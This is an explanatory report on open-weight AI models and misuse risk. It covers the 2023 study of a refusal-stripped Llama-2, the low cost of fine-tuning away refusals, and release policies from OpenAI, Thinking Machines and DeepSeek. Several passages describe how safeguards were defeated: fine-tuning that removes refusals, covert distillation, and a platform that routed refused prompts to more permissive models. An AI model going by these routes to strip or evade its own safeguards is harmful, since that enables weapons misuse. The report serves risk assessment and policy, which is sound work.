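# Open-weight AI models and who can obtain dangerous capabilities

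## What a public release of model weights hands over

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and change. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor what they do and cut them off. OpenAI and Anthropic keep their strongest models closed. Several Chinese companies, including Moonshot AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish models for download, and OpenAI, Meta, Google and Nvidia publish some of theirs.

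A leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Open weights let people with far less money study such a model, test it for flaws and adapt it, while keeping sensitive data on their own machines (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). But anyone can download the same weights, including the few who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. People disagree about how much danger that adds and whether withholding the weights would reduce it.

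### Where knowledge and refusals come from

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and returns a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the billions or trillions of numbers inside the function, which it multiplies and adds to compute those probabilities. The program that runs them is short and usually public, so for practical purposes the file of weights is the model.

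Developers begin with random weights and an enormous body of text. A training program runs the model on a passage and computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is 0.69 when that probability is one half and 4.6 when it is one in a hundred. The program then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty and moves on to more text. This stage is called pre-training. After trillions of tokens, the model can reproduce grammar, history and programming, along with whatever virology or hacking the text contained.

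After its initial training, a model can continue text, but it does not dependably answer a question or decline one. Developers therefore train it further, first on a far smaller collection of example answers and then on scores that people, other models or automatic checks give to its own attempts. Some of the training requests ask for help with weapons or crime, and for those a refusal scores highest. This training changes how the model responds but usually leaves the underlying knowledge in place. The refusal behavior is stored in the same weights as everything else, so a developer cannot secure it separately.

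Further training of this kind is called fine-tuning, and anyone who has the weights can do it. A clinic can adapt a model to write medical notes, and speakers of a minority language that the developer neglected can improve the model's ability in it. Fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities, but with enough computing power it also adds to them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's newest model as the earlier Kimi K3 with much more training after the first stage. Fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's refusals, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that this is quick and cheap.

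### Open-weight and open source

People often say "open source" when they mean open-weight. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence to use and alter it for any purpose. An open-source AI model would include its training code and a description of its training data detailed enough for a skilled outsider to build a similar model. Hardly any well-known model meets that standard. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases and found none with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

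Bengio and colleagues describe the options for releasing a model as a scale. It runs from models that no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to downloadable weights, and finally to weights released with data and code and no restrictions. Some programming interfaces let customers fine-tune a model that stays on the developer's machines. Making the weights downloadable is the step that matters for misuse, because someone who wants to alter a model and run it in private does not need its training data.

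### Which safeguards survive the download

A company that serves a closed model can place many safeguards between a harmful request and a harmful answer, but very few of them are included when a model's weights are released.

- Trained refusals do travel, because they are in the weights. They last until someone trains or edits them away.
- Filters on input and output are separate programs that read each request or answer and block some of them. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, but whoever runs the model decides whether to switch them on.
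- Monitoring lets a company notice a pattern across many conversations when no single one looks alarming. A model on a private machine sends the developer no record of its use.
- Account bans need accounts. When Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported them, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* recounts. Someone running a downloaded model has no account to lose.
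- Patches reach every user of a closed service at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but has no means of making anyone adopt it.
- Withdrawal works on a service and fails on copies. DeepSeek (2026) announced that from 14 September every request to its hosted V4-Pro model would go to the newer V4.1-Flash instead. No such switch reaches a model on somebody else's computer.

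Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that an open-weight model is like a helper that "you just get to take home". Its safeguards offer little protection against a determined user, and the UK AI Security Institute says that anyone can trivially disable them. Cappos goes a little too far, though, in calling them "effectively meaningless". A freshly downloaded model still refuses many requests, and the Institute considers even removable filters useful against accidents and unsophisticated users, and for companies building products on the model.

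Many people use open-weight models through the developer's website or a cloud company instead of downloading them. The host can then filter, monitor and ban just as it could with a closed model, but these safeguards apply only to people who use a hosted version. Bengio and colleagues add that an attacker can study an open-weight model in private, find its weak points, and then try to exploit the same weaknesses in closed models of similar design.

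### Why nobody can take a release back

A download is a complete copy and works without the original. If a developer regrets a release, it can ask Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, to remove the page. That deters casual users, but a motivated one will look for a copy that somebody else has uploaded or kept. Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no way to roll back all the copies. The UK AI Security Institute agrees, but notes that stopping downloads still slows the spread and that a developer can get people to stop using an old model sooner by offering a safer replacement. The replacement will attract people who simply want a good model, but not those who prefer the old one because of its faults.

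Withdrawing an obscure model quickly might still keep it from spreading. According to Hugging Face's summer report, as described in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026) from the Chinese financial news outlet 华尔街见闻, 85.6% of the site's public models have been downloaded fewer than 200 times in total. The chance to contain a well-known model disappears almost immediately, because other people build on it. More than 170,000 models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to the site's autumn report, as relayed in 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Deleting the original Qwen models would not remove these derivatives.

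Closed weights could end up in the same position through theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

Licences do little to control who can obtain dangerous capabilities. More than 80% of Chinese models with over 20 billion parameters have fairly permissive terms, according to Hugging Face figures cited in 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026), and the conditions that developers do impose concern business. The licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro is typical. It requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to the model and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year, and it requires very large products to display the model's name, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. The Chinese developer Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 by requiring a security review, but only of providers with revenue above 10 billion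 dollars, according to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*.

Licence terms like these can restrain a large cloud company, which is easy to identify, has assets to lose and employs lawyers, and they may keep some hosted copies under supervision. But to enforce a licence, the owner has to discover a breach and sue. A person planning a serious crime already risks prison, hides their activity, and will not be deterred by the prospect of breaching a contract. The developer has real control before publication, when it can still test the model, change it or withhold the weights.

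### Threshold, uplift and marginal risk

Developers and governments need a way to assess how dangerous a model is before deciding whether it is safe to publish. Much of the disagreement over open weights comes from people answering different questions about that danger, so the terms need careful definition.

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which a developer or government requires stronger protection. A company might decide, for example, that any model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon needs extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 out of a similar concern, because testing could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. Developers can add filters and monitoring to a closed model, but these no longer apply once someone downloads an open-weight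 model. A developer whose open-weight model reaches the threshold therefore has to make it less capable or not publish it. The developer also has to test the model as an attacker might alter it. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI trained versions of them adversarially and reported that they stayed below its "High" threshold.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Suppose twenty beginners attempt a laboratory procedure with only the internet, and five succeed. Another twenty have the internet and a model, and ten succeed. The uplift is 25 percentage points. The figure depends on how skilled the people are, since an expert may gain nothing from advice that helps a beginner.

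Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. A model that explains how a common door lock works adds next to none, because books and videos explain it too. A model can give large uplift and still carry little marginal risk if an equally good one is already free to download. Moonshot reasoned similarly when it removed hacking-related material from K3.1 Pro's training. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do.

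The measure's weakness is that its baseline moves. If each of ten releases raises some risk by 5% over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though the total has risen by 63%. Bengio and colleagues warn of this kind of accumulation. They also note that it is hard to estimate what a release will add before anyone has used the model.

### The models available in late 2026

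The largest current release comes from Moonshot AI, in Beijing. The company launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026, The Wire China reported. It released the weights of the improved K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro scores within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding benchmark, though Constantin notes that nobody had checked the company's figures independently. According to a Hugging Face report relayed by 凤凰网, leading open models match closed ones on some benchmarks after two to five months.

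DeepSeek published V4.1-Flash in September under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions, and DeepSeek's release list (2026) shows a revised version from 17 October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.4 on 23 November but is withholding the weights until it completes its safety measures, according to Mynavi News' *「GLM-5.4」発表。新アーキテクチャ「Loop Transformer」で推論能力を強化、ウェイトも安全性対策後公開か* (2026). Z.ai gave no date for releasing them, and GLM-5.3 remains its newest downloadable flagship. In the United States, Thinking Machines Lab makes Inkling and Nvidia makes Nemotron 3 Ultra. OpenAI's gpt-oss models date from August 2025 and are small by comparison. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker behind MiMo, has focused on large models, while the French company Mistral has published both large and small ones.

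Whether a model runs on a laptop depends first on memory. A model's size in gigabytes is roughly its number of parameters, in billions, times the bits used to store each one, divided by eight. DeepSeek lists V4.1-Flash, which has 552 billion parameters, at 8-bit precision, so its size is about 552 gigabytes. Users can compress a model to around 4 bits per parameter with some loss of quality, and the table assumes they do. The memory figures are calculated from published or nominal sizes, and a running model needs somewhat more.

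| Model | Maker | Parameters | Memory at 4 bits | Suitable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Large server or several linked servers |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 952 billion | 476 GB | Server |
| GLM-5.4 (weights not yet out) | Z.ai | about 750 billion | 375 GB | Server |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | 561 billion | 281 GB | Server |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek | 552 billion | 276 GB | Server |
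| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | about 120 billion | 60 GB | One data-centre card or a powerful workstation |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Alibaba | 27 billion | 14 GB | Laptop with ample memory |
| gpt-oss-20b | OpenAI | about 20 billion | 10 GB | Good laptop |

Many of the large models use a design called mixture of experts, which uses only some of the weights to process each token. K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights at a time, according to Metro Libre. This saves much computation but little memory, because the next token may use different weights.

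Needing a server is also less of a barrier than it sounds. Companies that own servers can run the big models in-house, as the financial firm Revolut did when it gave 2,000 engineers GLM-5.3, according to Xataka. Everyone else can rent a server from a cloud provider by the hour. Most downloads, though, are of much smaller models. Among models of known size on Hugging Face, those with under a billion parameters account for 83% of downloads to date and those with over 100 billion for about 1%, according to 华尔街见闻.

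## The argument that public releases set what everyone can obtain

Training a capable model takes millions of dollars, thousands of specialised chips and a skilled team, so very few people who want help with a crime could do it. Critics of open release argue that this barrier disappears once a company publishes the finished model, because others then only have to pay to alter and run it. On this view, the best public models determine what a person with a modest budget can obtain, whatever the developers intended.

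### The premises

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to fulfil it.
2. Someone who has the weights can remove the refusals cheaply.
3. Nobody can recall the copies.
4. So once a model with a dangerous capability is public, the cost of training it no longer limits who can have that capability.

The first premise separates what a model can do from what it will do. According to a commentary from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, capability sets the upper limit of the threat, and within that limit the important variable is how readily the model complies. Someone who removes a model's refusals gains whatever help it could already give, which may be a great deal or almost nothing. The premise is therefore worded with "may", and only testing can show how much help a particular model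 can give.

Companies that publish weights largely accept the other two premises. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that determined attackers could train away the models' refusals or train the models directly for harm, and that OpenAI could not then add protections or revoke access. Z.ai and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, call open release "one-directional" in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). The remaining disagreements are about whether public models have dangerous capabilities at all, and how much harm follows when people can obtain such capabilities.

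### The 2023 pandemic study

Among early work, *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, 2023), from Kevin Esvelt's biosecurity group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument most fully. The group recruited 17 people around Boston, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and had each play a would-be bioterrorist trying to obtain the 1918 influenza virus. It chose that virus because most people now have some immunity to its relatives, and it estimated a chance of about 95% that the virus would fail to spread if released.

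Participants put openly malicious requests to two versions of Llama-2-70B, Meta's largest public model at the time. One was Meta's own chat version. The other, nicknamed "Spicy", was a derivative that outside developers had trained to stop refusing and the researchers had trained further on virology papers. The requests were openly malicious because Meta's version almost always refused such requests, so it could stand in for a future model with dependable safeguards. Spicy showed what would happen to that model after release.

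Spicy nearly always tried to answer. After one to three hours, no participant had everything needed to obtain the virus, although one came very close. The researchers then checked the missing pieces and found that Spicy could supply each one if someone asked the right question. Spicy also invented references and facts, which wasted a lot of the participants' time. The researchers concluded that releasing more capable models would spread the means to acquire pandemic agents "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models were, and they proposed making developers legally liable for catastrophic misuse.

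The experiment is good evidence that safeguards fail after release, but weak evidence of uplift, because no group used the internet alone and the researchers acknowledged that the published literature already contains enough to map out several routes. They based their claim about future models on the pace of improvement, so later tests had to check it.

### Entry cost and access floor

A formula makes the argument's assumptions easier to see. It is a restatement of the reasoning above and not a result from the literature. For a public model *m* and a capability *c*, let the entry cost be

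E(m, c) = removal + adaptation + running

Removal is the cost of stripping out the refusals. Adaptation is the cost of any further training or extra software needed to bring the model up to level *c*. If no amount of adaptation would get it there, E is infinite. Running is the cost of hardware for as long as the task takes. E does not include what the developer spent on training, and this restates the argument's conclusion.

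The access floor for a budget *b* is the best capability that this money can buy:

F(b) = the highest c for which some public model m has E(m, c) ≤ b

Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100 and a person has $1,000. Model A gives level 40 for $300. Model B gives level 60 but first needs $5,000 of work and computing, so the floor, meaning the highest level this person can obtain, is 40. Then a hobbyist does the work on model B and uploads the result, which anyone else can run for $600. The floor rises to 60, although no developer has released anything new. If the maker of model B deletes the original, the floor stays at 60 because the copies still work.

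The floor can rise but not fall because F is a maximum over all public models. A new release adds an option, which can't lower the maximum, and earlier options remain available because copies persist. E tends to fall for models that are already public, as people share modified versions and computing gets cheaper.

That result assumes that copies of models survive, as those of popular models do, and that the price of computing does not rise for long. A severe chip shortage could temporarily lower the floor for small budgets, but no developer could cause one. Better defences, such as patched software or stockpiled vaccines, reduce the harm a given capability can do, but they do not change the floor.

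A company that publishes no weights can still expand what everyone can obtain if others train public models on its model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes covert distillation campaigns against Claude to seven laboratories based in China, and warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to the copy. The attribution is Anthropic's own, and several of the companies it names are its competitors. If it is right, some capabilities of closed models reach the public after a delay and without the original safeguards.

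### A worked example

OpenAI reports that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. Gopal and colleagues put the rental price of a server with eight comparable but older chips at $15 to $25 an hour, with a midpoint of about $2.50 per chip-hour. At that rate, the training run would have cost about $5.25 million, not counting salaries, data and failed experiments.

For the other side of the comparison, the same paper reports that removing the refusals from Llama-2 had cost about $200 and that the group's further training on virology papers cost about $20. These figures serve here as rough estimates for gpt-oss-120b, although it has a different design. OpenAI says the model runs on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory.

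| Item | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model | 2.1 million chip-hours at $2.50 | $5,250,000 |
| Removal | Llama-2 figure from Gopal and colleagues | $200 |
| Adaptation | Llama-2-70B figure from Gopal and colleagues | $20 |
| Running | 100 hours on one chip at $2.50 | $250 |
| Entry cost | Removal, adaptation and running | $470 |

The training run costs about 11,000 times as much as entry. Training would cost far more than entry even if the borrowed figures were badly off. If removal cost a hundred times more, entry would cost about $20,000, and training would still cost about 260 times as much.

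The $470 buys a version of gpt-oss-120b that no longer refuses, with whatever abilities that model has. It would not raise the model to the level of biological or cyber capability that OpenAI labels "High", which OpenAI could not reach with its own specialists and training systems. E for that level was therefore more than OpenAI spent. Adaptation can also have little effect, as with the $20 of virology training, which made no appreciable difference to the accuracy of Spicy's answers.

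Larger models cost more to run. Kimi K3 needs about 1,400 gigabytes even when compressed, which requires 18 such chips, or in practice three eight-chip servers. At the same prices, these would cost between $45 and $75 an hour, or up to $7,500 for a hundred hours. Tse and colleagues argue that the largest models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. That is a fair description of whoever modifies the model first, since training a model of this size takes much more memory than running it, and few people know how to do it. But they also point out that a single modified copy can reach many users. Those users need only the rental fee and enough skill to start the servers.

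### How the number of able actors grows

As entry gets cheaper, more people can afford it, and how fast their number grows depends on how money is distributed among them. Suppose, for illustration, that each tenfold drop in price means ten times as many people can pay. If 100 organisations could pay $5.25 million for a training run, then about 1.1 million people or groups could pay $470. The growth levels off once nearly everybody can pay.

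The real change is smaller than this suggests, because hardly anyone planning an attack would have trained a model; they would have tried to get help from a closed one. The $470 should therefore be compared with the trouble and risk of misusing a service that its operator monitors. Anthropic's misuse report gives some idea of how much trouble that is.

### What monitoring catches

The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of biological research that could support weapons development. Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, no company had published such evidence before. It does not claim that any of the people involved, who were working scientists, meant harm. It withholds their names, institutions and countries, which protects people who may be innocent but also prevents outsiders from checking the account.

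In May 2026 an automatic filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways that could make it spread more easily and evade immunity. The proposal looked civilian, but the work was planned for a military institute. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic offers no service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and informed governments and other AI companies.

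A second researcher sent thousands of messages over several weeks to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on Anthropic's stronger models blocked this kind of work, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic judged that the researcher got mainly clerical help with study design and data analysis, and much less help than a stronger model would have given.

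If these scientists had downloaded a model instead, no blocked request would have started an investigation, and no accounts would have connected dozens of users to one platform. Nobody could have confined the bird flu work to a weak model either, because people who can download any model will take the strongest one they can run. The developer of a closed model can also block a whole subject at launch and reopen it gradually. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting that this would frustrate legitimate biologists.

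One of the report's weapons cases shows the limits of this visibility. A military researcher in China was building software to jam radar and suppress air defences, using both Claude and a model self-hosted on an internal network. Anthropic could ban the Claude accounts but could not block access to the self-hosted model.

Monitoring also failed to stop some work. The operator of the chikungunya platform returned within days and changed the software so that prompts Claude would refuse went to more permissive models from other companies. The virus research continued. Anthropic does not say whether any of those models was open-weight. In a third case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller had the much stronger Claude Opus 5 draft a full grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filter let it through because the proposal was about weakening a virus.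 By design, the filters largely did not hinder two projects on toxins, because they target known weapons that a novice might try to make and because the same toxin research can lead to painkillers.

So a well-organised group can repeatedly get past the restrictions on a closed model. The restrictions still delay the group, keep some of its work on weaker models and alert the authorities to its existence. An open release gives up these benefits, but they are smaller than a comparison with a $5 million training bill would imply.

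### Who makes the argument in 2026

The *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, makes a cautious version of this argument and recommends no particular policy. Bengio and colleagues write that open weights can worsen misuse by letting more people use and extend a model's capabilities without oversight. Their concern is highly motivated attackers, because they expect many users to have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. They think the benefits of releasing models too weak to be dangerous may well outweigh the added risk.

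On 27 July 2026, shortly after the release of Kimi K3, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on the company's website that open-weight models "potentially present a higher risk than closed models", because it is very hard to apply guardrails or monitor use and because nobody can withdraw the weights. He ranks this second among his worries, behind authoritarian governments building the most powerful models for themselves. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that he was answering accusations that Anthropic wanted to shield its closed-model business from competition. Anthropic does have a commercial interest here, but Amodei rejected a ban on open-weight models, the measure that would have served that interest best.

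Some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies using Chinese open-weight models. Amodei rejects such a ban because an attacker is unlikely to be a legitimate American business. In the formula, the ban would leave E unchanged for the attacker. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and he accepts that testing would have to be global and include China. The access floor makes this necessary, because people everywhere can download a dangerous model even if only one country publishes it. Amodei also doubts that wide access favours defenders, particularly in biology.

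In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Belfer Center, October 2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors imagine that a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical attack has already happened, and examine how specific mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could have contributed to it. The paper ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first such attack may occur. Its coverage of distributors is useful because the argument from entry cost depends on somebody hosting the models and their modified copies.

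Z.ai's position is perhaps the most telling, since the company publishes some of the strongest open weights in the world. Tse and colleagues defend open release at length, but they conclude that developers should set stricter limits on dangerous capability for open models than for closed ones, because after an open release the developer has no controls left to compensate for a mistake.

### From access to harm

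To cause harm, someone with access to a capability must also want to use it that way and, in biology, have laboratory skill, equipment and materials. The expected number of capable attackers is therefore the number of people with access, multiplied by the share who want to cause harm and the share of those who have the skill and materials. Suppose that one in 100,000 of the 1.1 million people who could afford entry in the earlier illustration wants to cause mass death, which is 11 people. If one in a hundred of those has the skill and materials, the expected number of capable attackers is about 0.1. A model that raised this last share to one in ten would raise the expected number to about one. All of these shares are invented, but they show that cheap access is most dangerous when the model also gives real uplift, and that having more users adds little danger if it gives none.

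Intent may be the scarcest of these. Gopal and colleagues cite an estimate that as many as 30,000 researchers have the laboratory skills to assemble an influenza virus. No deliberate pandemic has followed, which suggests that very few trained people want to start one. But these researchers spent years in universities and laboratories, among colleagues who might have noticed something wrong. If a model could replace much of that training, the skill would spread to people nobody had supervised.

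The history of terrorism gives some reassurance. An article from the Combating Terrorism Center on generative AI argues that many of the anticipated threats remain hypothetical, and that terrorists have historically preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effects of AI will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", and that terrorist groups will rely overwhelmingly on commercial models, open-source tools and widely available platforms instead of developing advanced systems themselves. That prediction supports the argument about entry cost as much as it weakens the alarm, because groups that use cheap, ready-made tools will get whatever capabilities the public models offer, including sophisticated ones once they come in a free download.

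The need for skill and materials is a much weaker barrier to cyberattacks, where an attacker needs no laboratory and a model can carry out many of the steps itself. Anthropic describes individual criminals and a lone activist who sustained attacks on several victims, which would have taken many skilled operators a year earlier. They used Claude, a closed and monitored model, so the cases cannot show that open weights caused the harm, but they do show how quickly access to a model can lead to harm when attackers lack only expertise.

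## The argument that released models stay below dangerous levels

Cheap access to a public model matters only if the model can do something dangerous once its safeguards are removed. Developers who publish weights usually accept that anyone can remove them, but say the modified model still would not help an attacker much.

A developer may defend a release by claiming that the model stays below a capability threshold even after an attacker has modified it as effectively as anyone could, or by claiming that it adds little to what people can already download. A statement that a release poses "no significant new risk" could mean either, but the claims need different evidence, and one can be true when the other is false.

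### The absolute claim and the relative claim

Let *c* be the most dangerous capability that anyone could get out of a new model by modifying it. Let *T* be the capability threshold and *P* the level of the strongest model already public. The claims are then:

Absolute claim: c < T

Relative claim: c − P ≤ d

Here *d* is the largest increase that the developer considers negligible. Suppose capability runs from 0 to 100, the threshold is 70 and *d* is 5.

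| Strongest public model | New model at its worst | Below the threshold of 70? | Adds 5 or less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 53 | Yes | Yes |
| 50 | 65 | Yes | No |
| 75 | 77 | No | Yes |
| 50 | 80 | No | No |

A model at 65 is a large advance on a public model at 50 but still below the threshold. A model at 77 is dangerous, but people can already download one at 75. The second case causes the most confusion because a critic can truthfully say that the developer is publishing a dangerous model, while the developer can truthfully reply that withholding the weights would protect hardly anyone.

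The absolute claim, that the new model would not give anyone a dangerous capability, answers the argument from entry cost better than the relative claim, that this release makes little difference. But the absolute claim is also harder to establish. If testers fail to get dangerous help from a model, the model may be incapable of giving it, or the testers may have lacked skill or time. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told the Canadian House of Commons in February that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic could keep monitoring that model while it remained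 unsure, but a developer cannot monitor a model once it has released the weights.

Whether a model is below a dangerous level also depends on who is using it. Zhang finds that developers often leave their assumptions about attackers vague or unstated, and proposes that they specify six things before testing: the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. If a developer chooses the attacker after seeing the results, it can pick one the model would not have helped. Medical researchers register their plans before a trial for a similar reason.

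### Where the relative test came from

Zhang credits the concept of marginal risk to a 2024 paper by Kapoor and others. The US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration used the same kind of comparison in its 2024 report on open weights.

A relative test requires researchers to estimate what the same people could have done without the model. This addresses the weakness of studies such as the 2023 pandemic experiment, which had no internet-only group.

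The answer depends on the baseline, though. Suppose a new open-weight model lets someone reach level 60. Someone with only a search engine can reach 35, someone with the best existing open-weight model can reach 57, and someone who gets past a closed model's safeguards can reach 75. The new model then adds 25 points over the search engine, adds 3 over the existing open-weight model, and falls 15 short of the closed one. All three figures are correct, and a developer could quote whichever suits it. The comparison with the closed model is the least useful for deciding whether to release the new model, because the closed model's operator can still block requests and ban accounts. Zhang notes that such results are easy to misread because comparisons need a shared baseline, which is often difficult to establish.

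### OpenAI's judgement on gpt-oss

OpenAI made both claims when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Its researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible at harmful biological and cyber tasks, a method called malicious fine-tuning, and compared the result with other models. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reports that the maliciously trained gpt-oss performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields, so it had grounds to place gpt-oss below that threshold too.

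This reasoning is sound if OpenAI was right about o3 and if no one else could train gpt-oss to a higher level than OpenAI did. The second condition is plausible for 2025, because OpenAI has more expertise and computing power than almost any attacker. It becomes less plausible over time, because training methods improve and the weights remain available to anyone.

OpenAI was more guarded about how gpt-oss compared with other open-weight models. It found that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability available from open-weight models, but did not substantially advance it. OpenAI said these results contributed to its decision to release the model, which leaves unclear how much each one counted.

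### Thinking Machines' rule for Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) puts more weight on the relative claim. It explains that Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small are not among the most capable models in the world, so the company mainly asked whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. But it also calls a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability "important but not sufficient".

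Thinking Machines rightly noted that a model no more capable than its predecessors may still make a harmful capability easier to use, so it also considered how accessible Inkling was, how easily people could customise it, and what its ability to handle images and sound as well as text might add. A developer that looked only at the highest public capability would miss such changes. Suppose the strongest public model reaches level 60 but costs $2,000 to modify and run, and the best that a person with $300 can get is level 40. A new model that reaches 55 for $200 does not raise the highest public capability, but it raises the access floor for that person from 40 to 55.

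Thinking Machines staff tested the models for knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to apply it in realistic settings, and a wide range of other misuse. Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release. The company also fine-tuned the models to see how dangerous they could become. In the internal tests, both models performed in line with other open-weight models. From all the results, the company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

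Performing in line with other public models is reassuring only if those models are safe, and Thinking Machines does not assume they always will be. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and says releasing weights indiscriminately would be unsafe. For stronger models it favours staged release. A developer might first offer the model as a monitored service, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's machines, and publish the weights only when the evidence supports it. The company also thinks a model it holds back today could become safe to publish later, once potential victims have better defences.

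### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek has turned the comparison with other models into a formal system. Little was previously public about its approach. In September 2025, South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* cited a person familiar with the matter as saying that the company tested its models internally for severe risks. It also noted that Chinese developers, unlike American ones, did not announce the results of such tests.

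On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks: cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. According to the Beijing News reporter 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the company grades a model separately in each area, regardless of its overall ranking. A model could therefore receive a low grade for biology and a high one for hacking. DeepSeek compares the model with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the leading closed models.

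L1, the lowest level in DeepSeek's AI risk management policy, covers a model that is weaker in the area concerned than the strongest open-weight model in the reference group. Yicai journalist 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that DeepSeek can publish an L1 model's weights once the model passes the applicable safety assessments. This test is in one respect stricter than asking whether a model adds little, because an L1 model cannot raise the highest public capability at all. It could still give people with small budgets access to more capability if it is cheaper to run than the stronger model.

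L2 covers a model that equals or exceeds the strongest open-weight model but remains below the leading closed ones. Publishing such a model may increase the capabilities available to everyone, so DeepSeek requires much more. The technology journalist 程 (2026) gives the fullest account in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. DeepSeek must carry out a red-line analysis, which assesses how close the remaining risk comes to a level that the company treats as unacceptable. It must apply its protective measures strictly and prioritise those that still work after release, which favours filtering the training data over filtering the model's answers. It must also test the model without guardrails and consider, but not necessarily adopt, a staged release. The company's ethics committee must explicitly approve the release.

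L3 begins where a model equals or exceeds the leading closed models in the area. DeepSeek must again carry out a red-line analysis, and it may publish the weights only if the analysis finds a safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line. It must record that margin internally. The committee must again give its approval, as 刘 and 赵 both report. L3 therefore makes withholding the most capable models the default, though it still allows their release.

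If DeepSeek finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute a different version or remove the dangerous capability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

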